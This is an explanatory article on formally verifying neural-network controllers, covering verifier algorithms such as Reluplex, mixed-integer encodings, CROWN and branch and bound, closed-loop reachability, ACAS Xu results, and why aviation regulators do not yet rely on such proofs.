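# Formal verification of neural-network policies, and why regulators do not yet rely on it

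## What does it mean to verify a neural-network policy?

Formal verification of a neural-network policy means proving mathematically that a trained network which chooses actions will behave as a written specification requires in every situation the specification covers. A policy, also called a controller, maps what a system observes to what it does next. For example, it might map an aircraft's position to a turn command, or a patient's blood glucose to a dose of insulin. Engineers have been proving facts about circuits and conventional software for decades, but networks are harder because their behaviour follows from thousands or millions of numbers set by training, not from logic that someone wrote down.

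Much of the early work concerned ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that look up their advice in a very large table. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, issues horizontal turn advisories. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) recounts how researchers trained neural networks a thousandth of the table's size to replace it, because certified avionics have little memory. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces the study of such networks by formal methods to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. An annual competition has compared verification tools since 2020. Regulators do not yet rely on these tools' results when they approve a product, and understanding why requires knowing exactly what such a proof establishes.

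### A small controller and its plant

Consider an aircraft taxiing along a runway. Let x be its distance in metres from the centre line, positive to the right, and let the controller choose a sideways speed in metres per second. A very small network can do this job:

π(x) = ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−1 − x) − 1

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the most common building block of such networks. It computes ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which equals the input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Within a metre of the centre line, the formula reduces to π(x) = −x, so the policy steers the aircraft back at a speed proportional to its offset. Further out, the policy commands one metre per second towards the centre.

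A proof needs a mathematical model of the plant, which is the physical system that the controller acts on. If the controller decides every half second and the aircraft moves exactly as commanded, the model is next x = x + 0.5 π(x). The network then reads the new state x and issues a new command π(x), and the cycle repeats. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes f for the plant and combines it with the network into a single function, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), which takes the system from one state to the next.

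Practical networks have more of the same parts. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry, applies ReLU and passes the result to the next layer. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes the ACAS Xu compression as 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 units. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. That network then picks one of five advisories: weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, strong right turn or do nothing.

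A specification of a network's behaviour has the form "for every input x in X, the output π(x) lies in Y". For the taxiing controller, a specification might require that whenever the aircraft is between 0.5 and 5 metres to the right, the command is a leftward speed of between 0.5 and 1 metre per second. Here X is the interval from 0.5 to 5 and, since leftward speeds are negative, Y is the interval from −1 to −0.5. If x is between 0.5 and 1, then π(x) = −x, and if x is between 1 and 5, then π(x) = −1. Both outputs lie in Y, so these two cases prove the specification for all of the infinitely many positions in X. Checking every case this way is infeasible for a network with 300 ReLU units, because each unit may be on or off and there can be as many as 2^300 combinations. Practical verifiers therefore need more efficient methods.

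Some requirements are hard to state in this form. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that specifying a correct animal classifier would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog, and anyone who had that definition would hardly need the network. Requirements for controllers with a few physical inputs are easier to state, but someone who knows the application still has to choose the right X and Y.

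### Proof and testing

Testing is the usual way to gain confidence in a controller. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), a network steers a taxiing aircraft using runway images. In simulations from nine starting positions, the aircraft always stayed on the runway and converged to near its centre. These results are evidence in the network's favour, but they don't cover any other starting position.

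A network that is accurate on the tested inputs can be far off on others, as a small example in Bollig's lecture notes shows. One network with three ReLU units computes the larger of two numbers exactly. A second network, with the same shape but different weights, comes close to the maximum on three inputs, returning 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). For (−1, −5), however, it returns about 4.07, when the maximum is −1.

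Larger numbers of tests support a statistical claim. Suppose engineers draw a million starting states at random, run the controller from each and see no failures. If a run fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million, provided that the draws follow the same distribution as real operation. For many products that is strong evidence. However, it doesn't show where any remaining failures are, and the bound no longer applies if the conditions of use change or an adversary chooses the starting state.

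Bak and Tran tested the ACAS Xu networks in a hundred batches of simulated random encounters. Each batch had 1.5 million encounters, the number used in an earlier risk assessment. When the two aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch produced an average of 17.07 near mid-air collisions. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07. That is seven near-collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the hundred batches had none, and a team that ran only one of those batches would have reported no near-collisions.

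The researchers also searched systematically, working backwards from the collision states to see whether any legitimate starting state led to them. The search found real collisions of the original system within about a minute. After refining the search, they found a collision in which the system's own aircraft was flying at 964 feet per second. Among the sampled collisions with vertical closing, that aircraft's highest speed was 343 feet per second. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system commanded a turn that took it back into that path. Developers often score a collision avoidance system by comparing the number of collisions with and without it over many simulations, so a system can score well even if it causes some collisions itself.

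A proof closes these gaps only for the system as modelled. Formal methods consider all outcomes "under a set of assumptions", according to the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). Bak and Tran assume that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and that the other aircraft also keeps a constant speed, changes heading once a second and follows each advisory exactly and at once. They also assume noiseless sensors and check for collisions only at one-second intervals. These generous assumptions do not weaken the negative result, because a system that fails in ideal conditions has a real defect, but they matter a great deal for a positive result. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) puts the probability of a near mid-air collision below 0.0605 for its own dynamics model, but states that with looser assumptions some hostile combination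 of accelerations would probably produce a collision.

A proof also applies only to the exact system it analyzes. Bak and Tran proved safety for one range of conditions, with the system's own aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but they analyzed a version that rounds its inputs to a grid before the networks run. Their proof does not cover the original system, which has no such rounding. For the same reason, an earlier proof about a network no longer holds once the network is retrained.

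### What a verifier can return

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to prove the specification or find a counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output falls outside Y. It returns one of three results. "Proved" means no counterexample exists. "Violated" comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. "Unknown" means the program ran out of time or its method was inconclusive.

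A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. The scoring of the annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), reflects this distinction. A tool earns 10 points for correctly reporting that a property holds or is violated, earns nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong result. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers use this rule because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance.

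The taxiing controller shows how a sound verifier can fail to decide whether a property holds. The commanded speed always stays between −1 and 1 for offsets up to five metres on either side, but a crude verifier might bound the two ReLU terms separately. The first ranges from 0 to 6 and the second from 0 to 4, so the verifier would conclude that their difference, less one, lies between −5 and 5. These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the property, because they ignore the fact that both terms depend on the same x. The verifier has no counterexample either, so it has to return "unknown". *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to split the problem into smaller cases and bound each separately.

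Bollig shows that, for ReLU networks and specifications built from linear inequalities, an algorithm can in principle always decide whether a network meets its specification. In practice, complete verifiers still time out on hard problems. Falsifiers, by contrast, only search for counterexamples. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) rates them as effective at finding bugs, but failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the policy meets its specification.

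### One decision or the whole loop

Open-loop verification checks only the network's input-output behaviour. For example, a much-studied ACAS Xu property requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Closed-loop verification checks how the network and the plant it controls affect each other over time. Julian and Kochenderfer regard open-loop properties like those for ACAS Xu as "only sanity checks" that should hold but do not establish that the aircraft stay apart.

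The taxiing controller is a simpler example of the same problem. Its open-loop property, that it steers left when the aircraft is to the right, holds for any aircraft the network is fitted to. Suppose the controller now decides every 2.5 seconds instead of every half second, so that next x = x + 2.5 π(x). An aircraft that starts 0.4 metres to the right goes to 0.6 metres left, then 0.9 right, then 1.35 left, then 1.15 right, and then alternates between the last two positions forever. Every command steers in the correct direction. The fault lies in the combination of network and plant, so no analysis of the network alone could reveal it.

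Closed-loop properties include safety and reach properties. A safety property holds if the system never enters a forbidden set of states. For example, an aircraft that starts within five metres of the centre line never reaches the runway edge. A reach property holds if the system enters a goal set of states, such as when the aircraft, from the same starting positions, comes within ten centimetres of the centre line inside six seconds. The taxiing controller has both properties when it makes a decision every half second. Akinwande and colleagues write I for the set of starting states, A(t) for the unsafe states at step t, G for the goal and T for the last step considered. Safety then means that at every step t up to T, no state reachable from I is in A(t). Reaching the goal means that from every starting state in I, the system is in G at some step up to T. Both definitions cover only steps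 up to T, so a proof of safety for 20 steps does not show that the system is safe at step 21.

Whether a policy is safe is independent of whether it achieves its goal, since a parked aircraft is safe but never reaches its destination. Manganaris and colleagues combine several requirements in an example where a robot in an office building must never enter the conference room while it is occupied, must visit the break room at least once, and must keep returning to two offices indefinitely.

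A system is stable at a resting point if, whenever it starts close to that point, it stays close indefinitely and eventually settles there. The taxiing controller is stable at the centre line when it makes a decision every half second, because an offset of less than a metre halves at every step, but not when it makes one every 2.5 seconds.

Local robustness, by contrast, is an open-loop property. It requires that small changes to an input change the output little or not at all. For example, it might require that the taxiing aircraft's commanded speed change by at most a tenth of a metre per second when the sensor misreads the aircraft's offset by up to ten centimetres. A network that chooses among categories is usually required to keep the same choice, so that a little noise in a camera image does not turn one traffic sign into another. A robust network can still be wrong, because robustness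 limits only how much the output changes, not whether it is correct.

### The regulator's vocabulary

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product meets the requirements that apply to it, and a means of compliance is a method the regulator accepts for showing that the product meets one of them. The means of compliance published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) are not binding. According to EASA's *FAQ n.19117*, an applicant who follows one has a presumption of compliance, while an applicant who uses another method must provide evidence that it meets the intent of the rule. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which engineers design a system to work as intended, such as ranges of speed, weather and visibility. EASA's guidance on machine learning calls these conditions the "operational domain" for the whole system, and reserves "operational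 design domain" for a more detailed refinement that applies to the machine-learning component. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO/IEC's international standard *Systems and software engineering* requires it to contain a top-level claim, the argument for that claim, and the supporting evidence and explicit assumptions. A proof about a policy would be evidence in such a case, and the plant model would be one of the assumptions. The set X would have to cover the whole operational design domain, or the applicant would need another argument for the part it leaves out.

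## How can a property of the network alone be proved?

Verifiers deal with the on and off states of ReLU units in two main ways. Some describe each unit exactly and let a solver search through the combinations. Others compute guaranteed limits on the output, which is much cheaper, and divide the problem into smaller cases when the limits are too wide. A network with two units is enough to show how both approaches work:

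a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(x − 0.5)

y = a − b

The network might be a brake controller, with x as the vehicle's excess speed, between −1 and 1, and y as the braking force. The specification requires that y never exceed 0.6. Since y is 0 when x is negative, equals x between 0 and 0.5, and stays at 0.5 after that, the specification holds, but a verifier has to prove this from the formula alone.

### Case splits for a satisfiability solver

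A satisfiability solver is a program that decides whether any assignment of values meets a list of conditions. To use one as a verifier, engineers give it the network, the input range and the condition y > 0.6, which is the opposite of the specification. Any values the solver finds that meet all the conditions are a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, the specification holds.

ReLU is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces. For a unit with input z and output h, the exact encoding is

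(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0)

The example has two units and therefore four cases:

| Unit a | Unit b | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 |
| on | off | x is between 0 and 0.5, and y = x |
| off | off | y = 0 |
| off | on | impossible, because x would have to be below 0 and above 0.5 |

No case allows y > 0.6, so the specification holds. Only linear conditions remain within each case, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for such conditions, can efficiently check whether they can all hold together.

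Because the number of cases doubles with every unit, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reduced the number of splits by building ReLU into the simplex method. The algorithm, also called Reluplex, represents each unit by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. It starts with values that may break some of the conditions and repairs these violations one at a time. If a unit's two values do not satisfy ReLU, for example an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, Reluplex first tries to repair the violation by changing one of them. It splits the unit into its on and off cases only after five such repairs.

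Two other techniques remove many of the remaining cases. After each split, Reluplex recomputes the range of values that each variable can take. If a unit's input can no longer be negative, the unit must be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about 10% of the units, the recomputed ranges determined the state of all the others. Reluplex also traces contradictions back to their cause. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the fifth, the algorithm can abandon the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

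### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLU units each. A network's inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of the two aircraft. It computes a score for each advisory, and the advisory with the lowest score wins. "Clear of conflict" is the advisory that requires no turn. The researchers wrote ten properties, including these six:

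| Situation and requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" does not win | 42 | proved on all | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
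| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" wins | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation after a "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" wins | 1 | violated | 11.1 hours |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn wins | 1 | timed out | – |

The 35 networks that sometimes gave "clear of conflict" the worst score had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, and the researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable. In the "weak left" case, the counterexample confirmed a discrepancy, also seen in simulations, between the network and the table it replaced.

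The running times depended heavily on the size of the input set. The property that timed out covered every angle and almost the full range of distances and speeds. The researchers also tested local robustness around five inputs. For one of them, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 in each input left the advisory unchanged, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

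Even so, Reluplex examined only a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible cases. It made about 1.5 million splits in the 110-hour experiment, or about 37,000 per network. Reluplex also did much better than general-purpose solvers on eight simpler properties with a four-hour limit. It solved all eight, each in under two minutes. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three, and none of the four satisfiability solvers solved more than two. These results are now mainly of historical interest. The annual verification competition still uses the ten properties, but in 2026 Ladner and colleagues gave tools only 116 seconds for each problem.

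### Mixed-integer constraints

Optimisation software offers another exact encoding. A mixed-integer linear program maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, with some of its variables restricted to whole numbers. A verifier can use one to find the largest possible y and compare it with 0.6. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode a unit whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u with a switch s that equals 0 or 1:

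h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·s

h ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

If s = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If s = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The constraints therefore describe ReLU exactly. A unit needs no switch if its input cannot change sign on the given input set.

Solvers usually begin by letting s take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, and then try s = 0 and s = 1 separately where necessary. This requires good values of l and u. In the example, unit a has l = −1 and u = 1, so when x = 0 the relaxed constraints allow a to be at most 0.5. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi an encoding with a single very large constant M in place of both limits. With M = 1,000, the relaxed constraints would allow a to reach 500 at the same point. This may partly explain why Gurobi timed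 out in their tests whenever it had to split cases.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how much the limits matter on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Verifying an image took 3.5 seconds on average, and the solver usually needed no splits. The average rose to 58 seconds when they computed l and u for all possible images instead of only for the small neighbourhood under study. With good limits, their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that alters a classification. For one classifier, they found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for the rest.

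### Interval and linear bounds

The simplest way to obtain such limits is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit for each unit, layer by layer. The upper limit of a weighted sum is calculated from the upper limits of the inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

In the example, x lies between −1 and 1, so a lies between 0 and 1. The input of b lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so b lies between 0 and 0.5. These ranges allow y to be as large as 1 − 0 = 1. As in the taxiing example, this bound is too loose to prove the specification. It combines a = 1 with b = 0, but no x gives both, because a = 1 requires x = 1 and b = 0 requires x to be at most 0.5.

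Linear bounds reduce this error by keeping track of how each unit depends on the input. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then its output satisfies

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin and stays below the graph. The two extreme lower lines, h = 0 and h = z, form a triangle with the upper line, and researchers call the region inside it the triangle relaxation. Relaxing the switch s in the mixed-integer encoding yields the same triangle.

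*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that uses such lines. To find an upper limit on the output, CROWN starts at the last layer and replaces each unit with its upper line if its weight is positive, or its lower line if its weight is negative. This gives a linear expression in the inputs of that layer's units, which are linear in the outputs of the layer before. CROWN substitutes these in and repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. The maximum of a linear expression over a box is easy to calculate by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression larger.

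In the example, a has a positive weight and b a negative one, so

y ≤ 0.5(x + 1) − α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.5α

The two terms in x partly cancel before the method takes any maximum, which does not happen in interval arithmetic. The benefit depends on the slope α. With α = 0, the bound on y is 1, no better than the interval bound, and with α = 1 it is 1.5, which is worse. The best choice is α = 0.5, which eliminates x and gives a bound of 0.75.

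A fixed rule for choosing slopes can easily miss the best value. One common rule sets α to 1 if the unit's input range extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. For b, this rule sets α to 0 and gains nothing. *Fast and Complete* (2020) treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient steps, much as training improves a network's weights. Researchers call this method alpha-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so the program can stop adjusting at any time without losing soundness.

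CROWN also needs the limits l and u for every unit. Li and colleagues explain that the tightest limits come from treating each unit as if it were the output and running the same backward calculation from there. Each run takes about as much computation as one gradient calculation in training. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core, although such bounds do not always show whether the property holds. The method also extends to smooth units such as tanh and sigmoid, and to operations such as sine and multiplication, which often appear in models of physical systems.

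The bound of 0.75 still does not prove that y stays below 0.6, and better slopes cannot lower it. At x = 0.5, the triangle for a allows an output of 0.75, although a's true output is 0.5, and the triangle for b allows 0. Any method that relaxes the units one at a time has to allow this combination. To rule it out, the verifier must either consider the units jointly or split the problem.

### Branch and bound

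Splitting unit a at zero completes the proof. Unit a's input is x, so the two cases are x from −1 to 0 and x from 0 to 1.

When x is between −1 and 0, both units are off and y = 0.

When x is between 0 and 1, a = x exactly. The input of b lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so b still needs a lower line. With α = 1, y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The larger of the two bounds is 0.5, which is below 0.6, so the specification holds for every x between −1 and 1.

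This procedure is a form of branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of unsettled cases, bounds each one, discards those whose bounds prove the specification, and splits the others. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that earlier verification methods are special cases of this scheme that differ in how they choose splits and compute bounds.

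A verifier can split either ReLU units or the ranges of the inputs. Input splitting suits controllers with only a few physical inputs. Li and colleagues describe a rule that multiplies the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and halves the range with the largest product. For a camera image with thousands of pixels, halving one pixel's range achieves little, so verifiers usually split ReLU units. Some verifiers estimate how much each possible split would improve the bound, and others try a few promising splits before choosing one.

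Better bounds reduce the number of cases. In the example, a verifier that used only interval bounds and kept halving the range of x would need ten pieces to prove y ≤ 0.6, while linear bounds need two. Most of the extra pieces lie between 0.5 and 1, where a piece of width w gives a bound of 0.5 + w and so must be narrower than about 0.1.

### Which methods are complete

Interval arithmetic and CROWN are sound but incomplete on their own. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) notes that verifiers become complete by combining such bounds with splitting. Reluplex and the mixed-integer encoding are also complete, at least in exact arithmetic. Tjeng and colleagues point out that when a complete verifier times out, users can settle more problems by raising the time limit.

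Some forms of splitting are incomplete. Suppose the specification were y ≤ 0.5, which is also true. Repeatedly halving the range of x with interval bounds would never prove it, because the upper bound, 0.5 + w, is above 0.5 for every width w. Splitting units works better because once the verifier has fixed a unit on or off, the relation between its input and output is exact. A finite number of units also requires only finitely many splits.

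The bounds must still take account of the splits. Suppose a verifier splits both units of the example and reaches the case in which a is off and b is on, which no input can produce. The output in this case would be y = 0 − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 − x. A plain bound calculation lets x range from −1 to 1 and returns an upper bound of 1.5. This is above 0.6 and no units remain to split, so the verifier cannot close the case.

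Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem by adding the conditions of each split to the bound with adjustable weights. In the impossible case, a is off only if −x ≥ 0, and b is on only if x − 0.5 ≥ 0. Any input that met both conditions would make both expressions at least zero, so adding positive multiples of them to y could only raise it. If both have the same weight β, then

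y ≤ 0.5 − x + β(−x) + β(x − 0.5) = 0.5 − x − 0.5β

The bound over the full range of x is 1.5 − 0.5β. With β = 2 it is 0.5, which is enough to close the case, and as β grows the bound falls without limit, which confirms that no input satisfies the conditions. Here the verifier could have shortened the range of x instead, but in a deep network the condition that a unit is on involves many inputs at once and generally cannot be expressed by shortening their individual ranges.

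### Why the leading tools use graphics processors

Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers relied on linear-programming solvers, which handle the conditions from splits directly but are slow on large networks and hard to run on graphics processors. CROWN's calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors perform quickly, and the same operations apply to every case. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines optimised slopes with split conditions, can process tens of thousands of cases at once, according to Li and colleagues.

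Wang and colleagues proved that, with the best weights, beta-CROWN solves a problem equivalent to the linear program, so it does not need vastly more splits to make up for loose bounds. Its bounds can be tighter than those of typical linear-programming verifiers because it improves the limits l and u along with the slopes and split weights, while those verifiers keep the limits fixed. On a set of image-classification problems, Wang and colleagues' verifier was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with a linear-programming solver.

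The tools that did best in the 2026 competition also combined linear bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors. Exact solvers remain useful too. Alpha-beta-CROWN passes some smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver, after using its own bounds to tighten the constraints. NeuralSAT, another competitor, combines quickly computed bounds with the conflict analysis of satisfiability solvers, so that when it finds a contradictory set of splits, it can avoid repeating it elsewhere.

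### Zonotopes and star sets

Some verifiers compute a set that contains all possible outputs and then check whether the set meets the specification. A box is the simplest such set, but it loses the relationships between values. A zonotope keeps some of them. It consists of all points of the form

c + e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + eₖgₖ

where c is a centre, the g's are fixed directions and each coefficient e lies between −1 and 1. Two values that depend on the same input share a coefficient, so their errors can cancel. Multiplication by a weight matrix turns one zonotope exactly into another. A ReLU whose input can have either sign needs an approximation, typically a band between two parallel lines, and this adds a new direction.

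In the example, the usual zonotope calculation gives y ≤ 0.875. This is tighter than the interval bound of 1 but looser than the best linear bound of 0.75, because zonotopes require the two lines around each unit to be parallel. CORA and PyRAT, two of the tools in the 2026 competition, use zonotopes.

A star set has the same form, but its coefficients can be constrained by any set of linear inequalities. It can therefore represent a ReLU split exactly, by dividing into two stars and adding an inequality to each. In the example, an exact calculation gives three stars: the output is 0 for x below 0, covers the range from 0 to 0.5 for x between 0 and 0.5, and is 0.5 for x above 0.5. Exact star-set analysis is complete for ReLU networks, but the number of stars can double at each split. To limit this growth, tools can use the triangle relaxation and keep a single star. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt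 University, tries approximations before exact analysis. When a property fails, NNV's exact analysis can construct the complete set of inputs that violate the property, which gives an engineer much more information than a single counterexample.

### Searching for counterexamples alongside the proof

Bounding cannot prove a false specification, so most verifiers also search for counterexamples, usually by projected gradient descent. This method starts from many inputs and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that brings the output fastest toward a violation. If an input leaves the allowed set X, the method moves it back to the nearest point in X.

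Suppose the example's specification were y ≤ 0.4, which is false. A search that starts at x = 0.2 would increase x, because y increases with x there, and would soon reach a counterexample such as x = 0.45. A search that starts at x = −0.5 would stay there, because small changes in x do not affect y. The method therefore uses many starting points.

For control problems, Li and colleagues recommend searching for a counterexample first, because finding one ends the work immediately. If the search fails, the verifier computes bounds once for the whole problem, which may be enough for a proof. If it isn't, the verifier begins branch and bound, repeating the search inside the smaller cases because counterexamples may be easier to find there.

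SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal competitor in 2026, uses only the first two steps, without any splitting. In the main track it found 1,007 counterexamples to alpha-beta-CROWN's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs to its 1,982. In these tests, simple search was therefore nearly as good at finding counterexamples, but most of the proofs needed more than a single round of bounds.

The search can also speed up the proof. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) treats verification as finding a network's maximum or minimum output. For a maximum, running the network on any input gives a lower limit, and the guaranteed bounds give an upper limit. In the example, running the network at x = 0.5 shows that the maximum of y is at least 0.5, and branch and bound shows that it is at most 0.5, so the maximum is exactly 0.5. The verifier can then discard any remaining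 case that cannot exceed this value.

Searching alone cannot replace the guaranteed bound. SobolBox, another tool in the 2026 competition, estimates a network's output range by sampling and optimisation, and reports that a property holds if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound, since the true range may be wider than the estimate.

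## How can a controller be proved safe as it runs?

Reachability analysis is the main way to prove closed-loop properties, such as that an aircraft never reaches the runway edge. It tracks the set of all positions the aircraft could occupy, instead of simulating a single path from one starting position.

### Following a set of states

The verifier begins with the set I of starting states and repeats three steps until it reaches the time limit T:

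1. Bound the network's output over the current set, using the same methods as for open-loop properties.
2. Push the set through the plant model, to obtain a new set that contains every state the system could enter next.
3. Compare the new set with the unsafe states and the goal.

Li and colleagues note that computing reachable sets exactly is generally intractable for nonlinear plants with neural-network controllers, so verifiers compute larger sets that contain them. If the set at one step contains every state reachable at that step, and the calculation for the next step leaves none out, the next set also contains every reachable state. By induction, this holds at every step. The system is safe up to T if none of the larger sets contains an unsafe state.

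If one of the computed sets of reachable states overlaps the unsafe states, the verifier has to return "unknown" unless it finds a real counterexample, because the system may never enter any of the states in the overlap.

To prove that a system reaches its goal, Akinwande and colleagues check whether the whole set of reachable states lies inside the goal at a single step. This test is stricter than the property, which allows different starting states to reach the goal at different times. Dividing the starting states into groups and testing each group separately makes the test less strict.

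*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) applies the procedure to a standard control problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the network chooses whether to push left, push right or do nothing. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible states into 341,523 rectangular cells and used a verifier to find every action the network could choose in each cell. When they used random samples instead, they missed one action in one cell, which is enough to make a proof unsound.

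They then computed the region the car could reach from each cell in one step and marked every cell that region overlapped. When they started from all cells and repeated the calculation, the marked set shrank until only the goal remained, which proved that the car always gets out of the valley. They had first needed to subdivide every cell that overlapped its own next region, because otherwise the calculation could not have ruled out the car staying in such a cell forever.

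The proof still held when the researchers added an unknown error of up to 0.25 to a push of size 1. But in simulations with the most unfavourable errors, the car escaped for any error below 0.5. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute part of this gap to the looseness of the computed sets.

### How errors accumulate

Within a metre of the centre line, the taxiing controller moves the aircraft by u = −0.5x at each decision, so the next x is x + u. For simplicity, suppose the controller follows this rule at every distance and the aircraft starts with x between −1 and 1.

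A verifier that passes only intervals from the network to the plant finds that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. It adds this to the interval for x and concludes that the next position lies between −1.5 and 1.5. In fact next x = 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. As in the open-loop examples, the interval calculation ignores a dependency, here the one between x and u. In a closed loop, the resulting error grows at every step:

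| Step | Interval calculation | True set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±1.5 | ±0.5 |
| 2 | ±2.25 | ±0.25 |
| 5 | ±7.6 | ±0.03 |
| 10 | ±57.7 | ±0.001 |

Errors also arise when a verifier stores a separate range for each state variable. Suppose the state has two variables and the plant rotates it by 45 degrees at each step. If the verifier stores the set of possible states as an upright square, it must make the square about 1.41 times as wide at each step to contain the rotated one. After eight steps, the true set is back where it began, but the verifier's square is 16 times as wide as at the start. Researchers call this the wrapping effect.

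According to Manganaris and colleagues, early methods for closed-loop verification often had large errors of these kinds. Frequent decisions can make the problem worse. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual competition for closed-loop verifiers. In one benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart for ten seconds, making a decision every 0.02 seconds, for a total of 500 steps. Most of the tools could not analyze it, and the organisers suggest that one reason is how often the controller makes decisions.

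### Keeping the state and the action together

Storing formulas instead of intervals fixes this. If e is the unknown starting position, between −1 and 1, then x = e and u = −0.5e, so the next position is x + u = 0.5e. After ten steps the position is exactly e/1024. With a real network, u is not a simple multiple of x, but linear bounds like those of CROWN let the verifier write u as a linear function of x plus a small independent error. Only the error accumulates. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) tracks such linear relations through the whole control loop.

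Many plants are nonlinear, and for these a linear formula loses too much. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial in the starting state and an interval that covers whatever the polynomial leaves out. Suppose that an uneven runway adds a drift of 0.1x² to each step, so that next x = 0.5x + 0.1x². After two steps the position is

0.25e + 0.075e² + 0.01e³ + 0.001e⁴

A Taylor model of degree two keeps the first two terms and replaces the rest with an interval of ±0.011. This keeps the formula short no matter how many steps follow, but introduces a small error each time.

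A polynomial zonotope extends an ordinary zonotope by also allowing powers and products of the shared coefficients, and it represents errors with additional independent coefficients. Adding or multiplying two such sets introduces no error. Polynomial zonotopes can also be curved, which helps because a network's possible outputs usually form a complicated shape that a convex set fits badly, as *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) explains.

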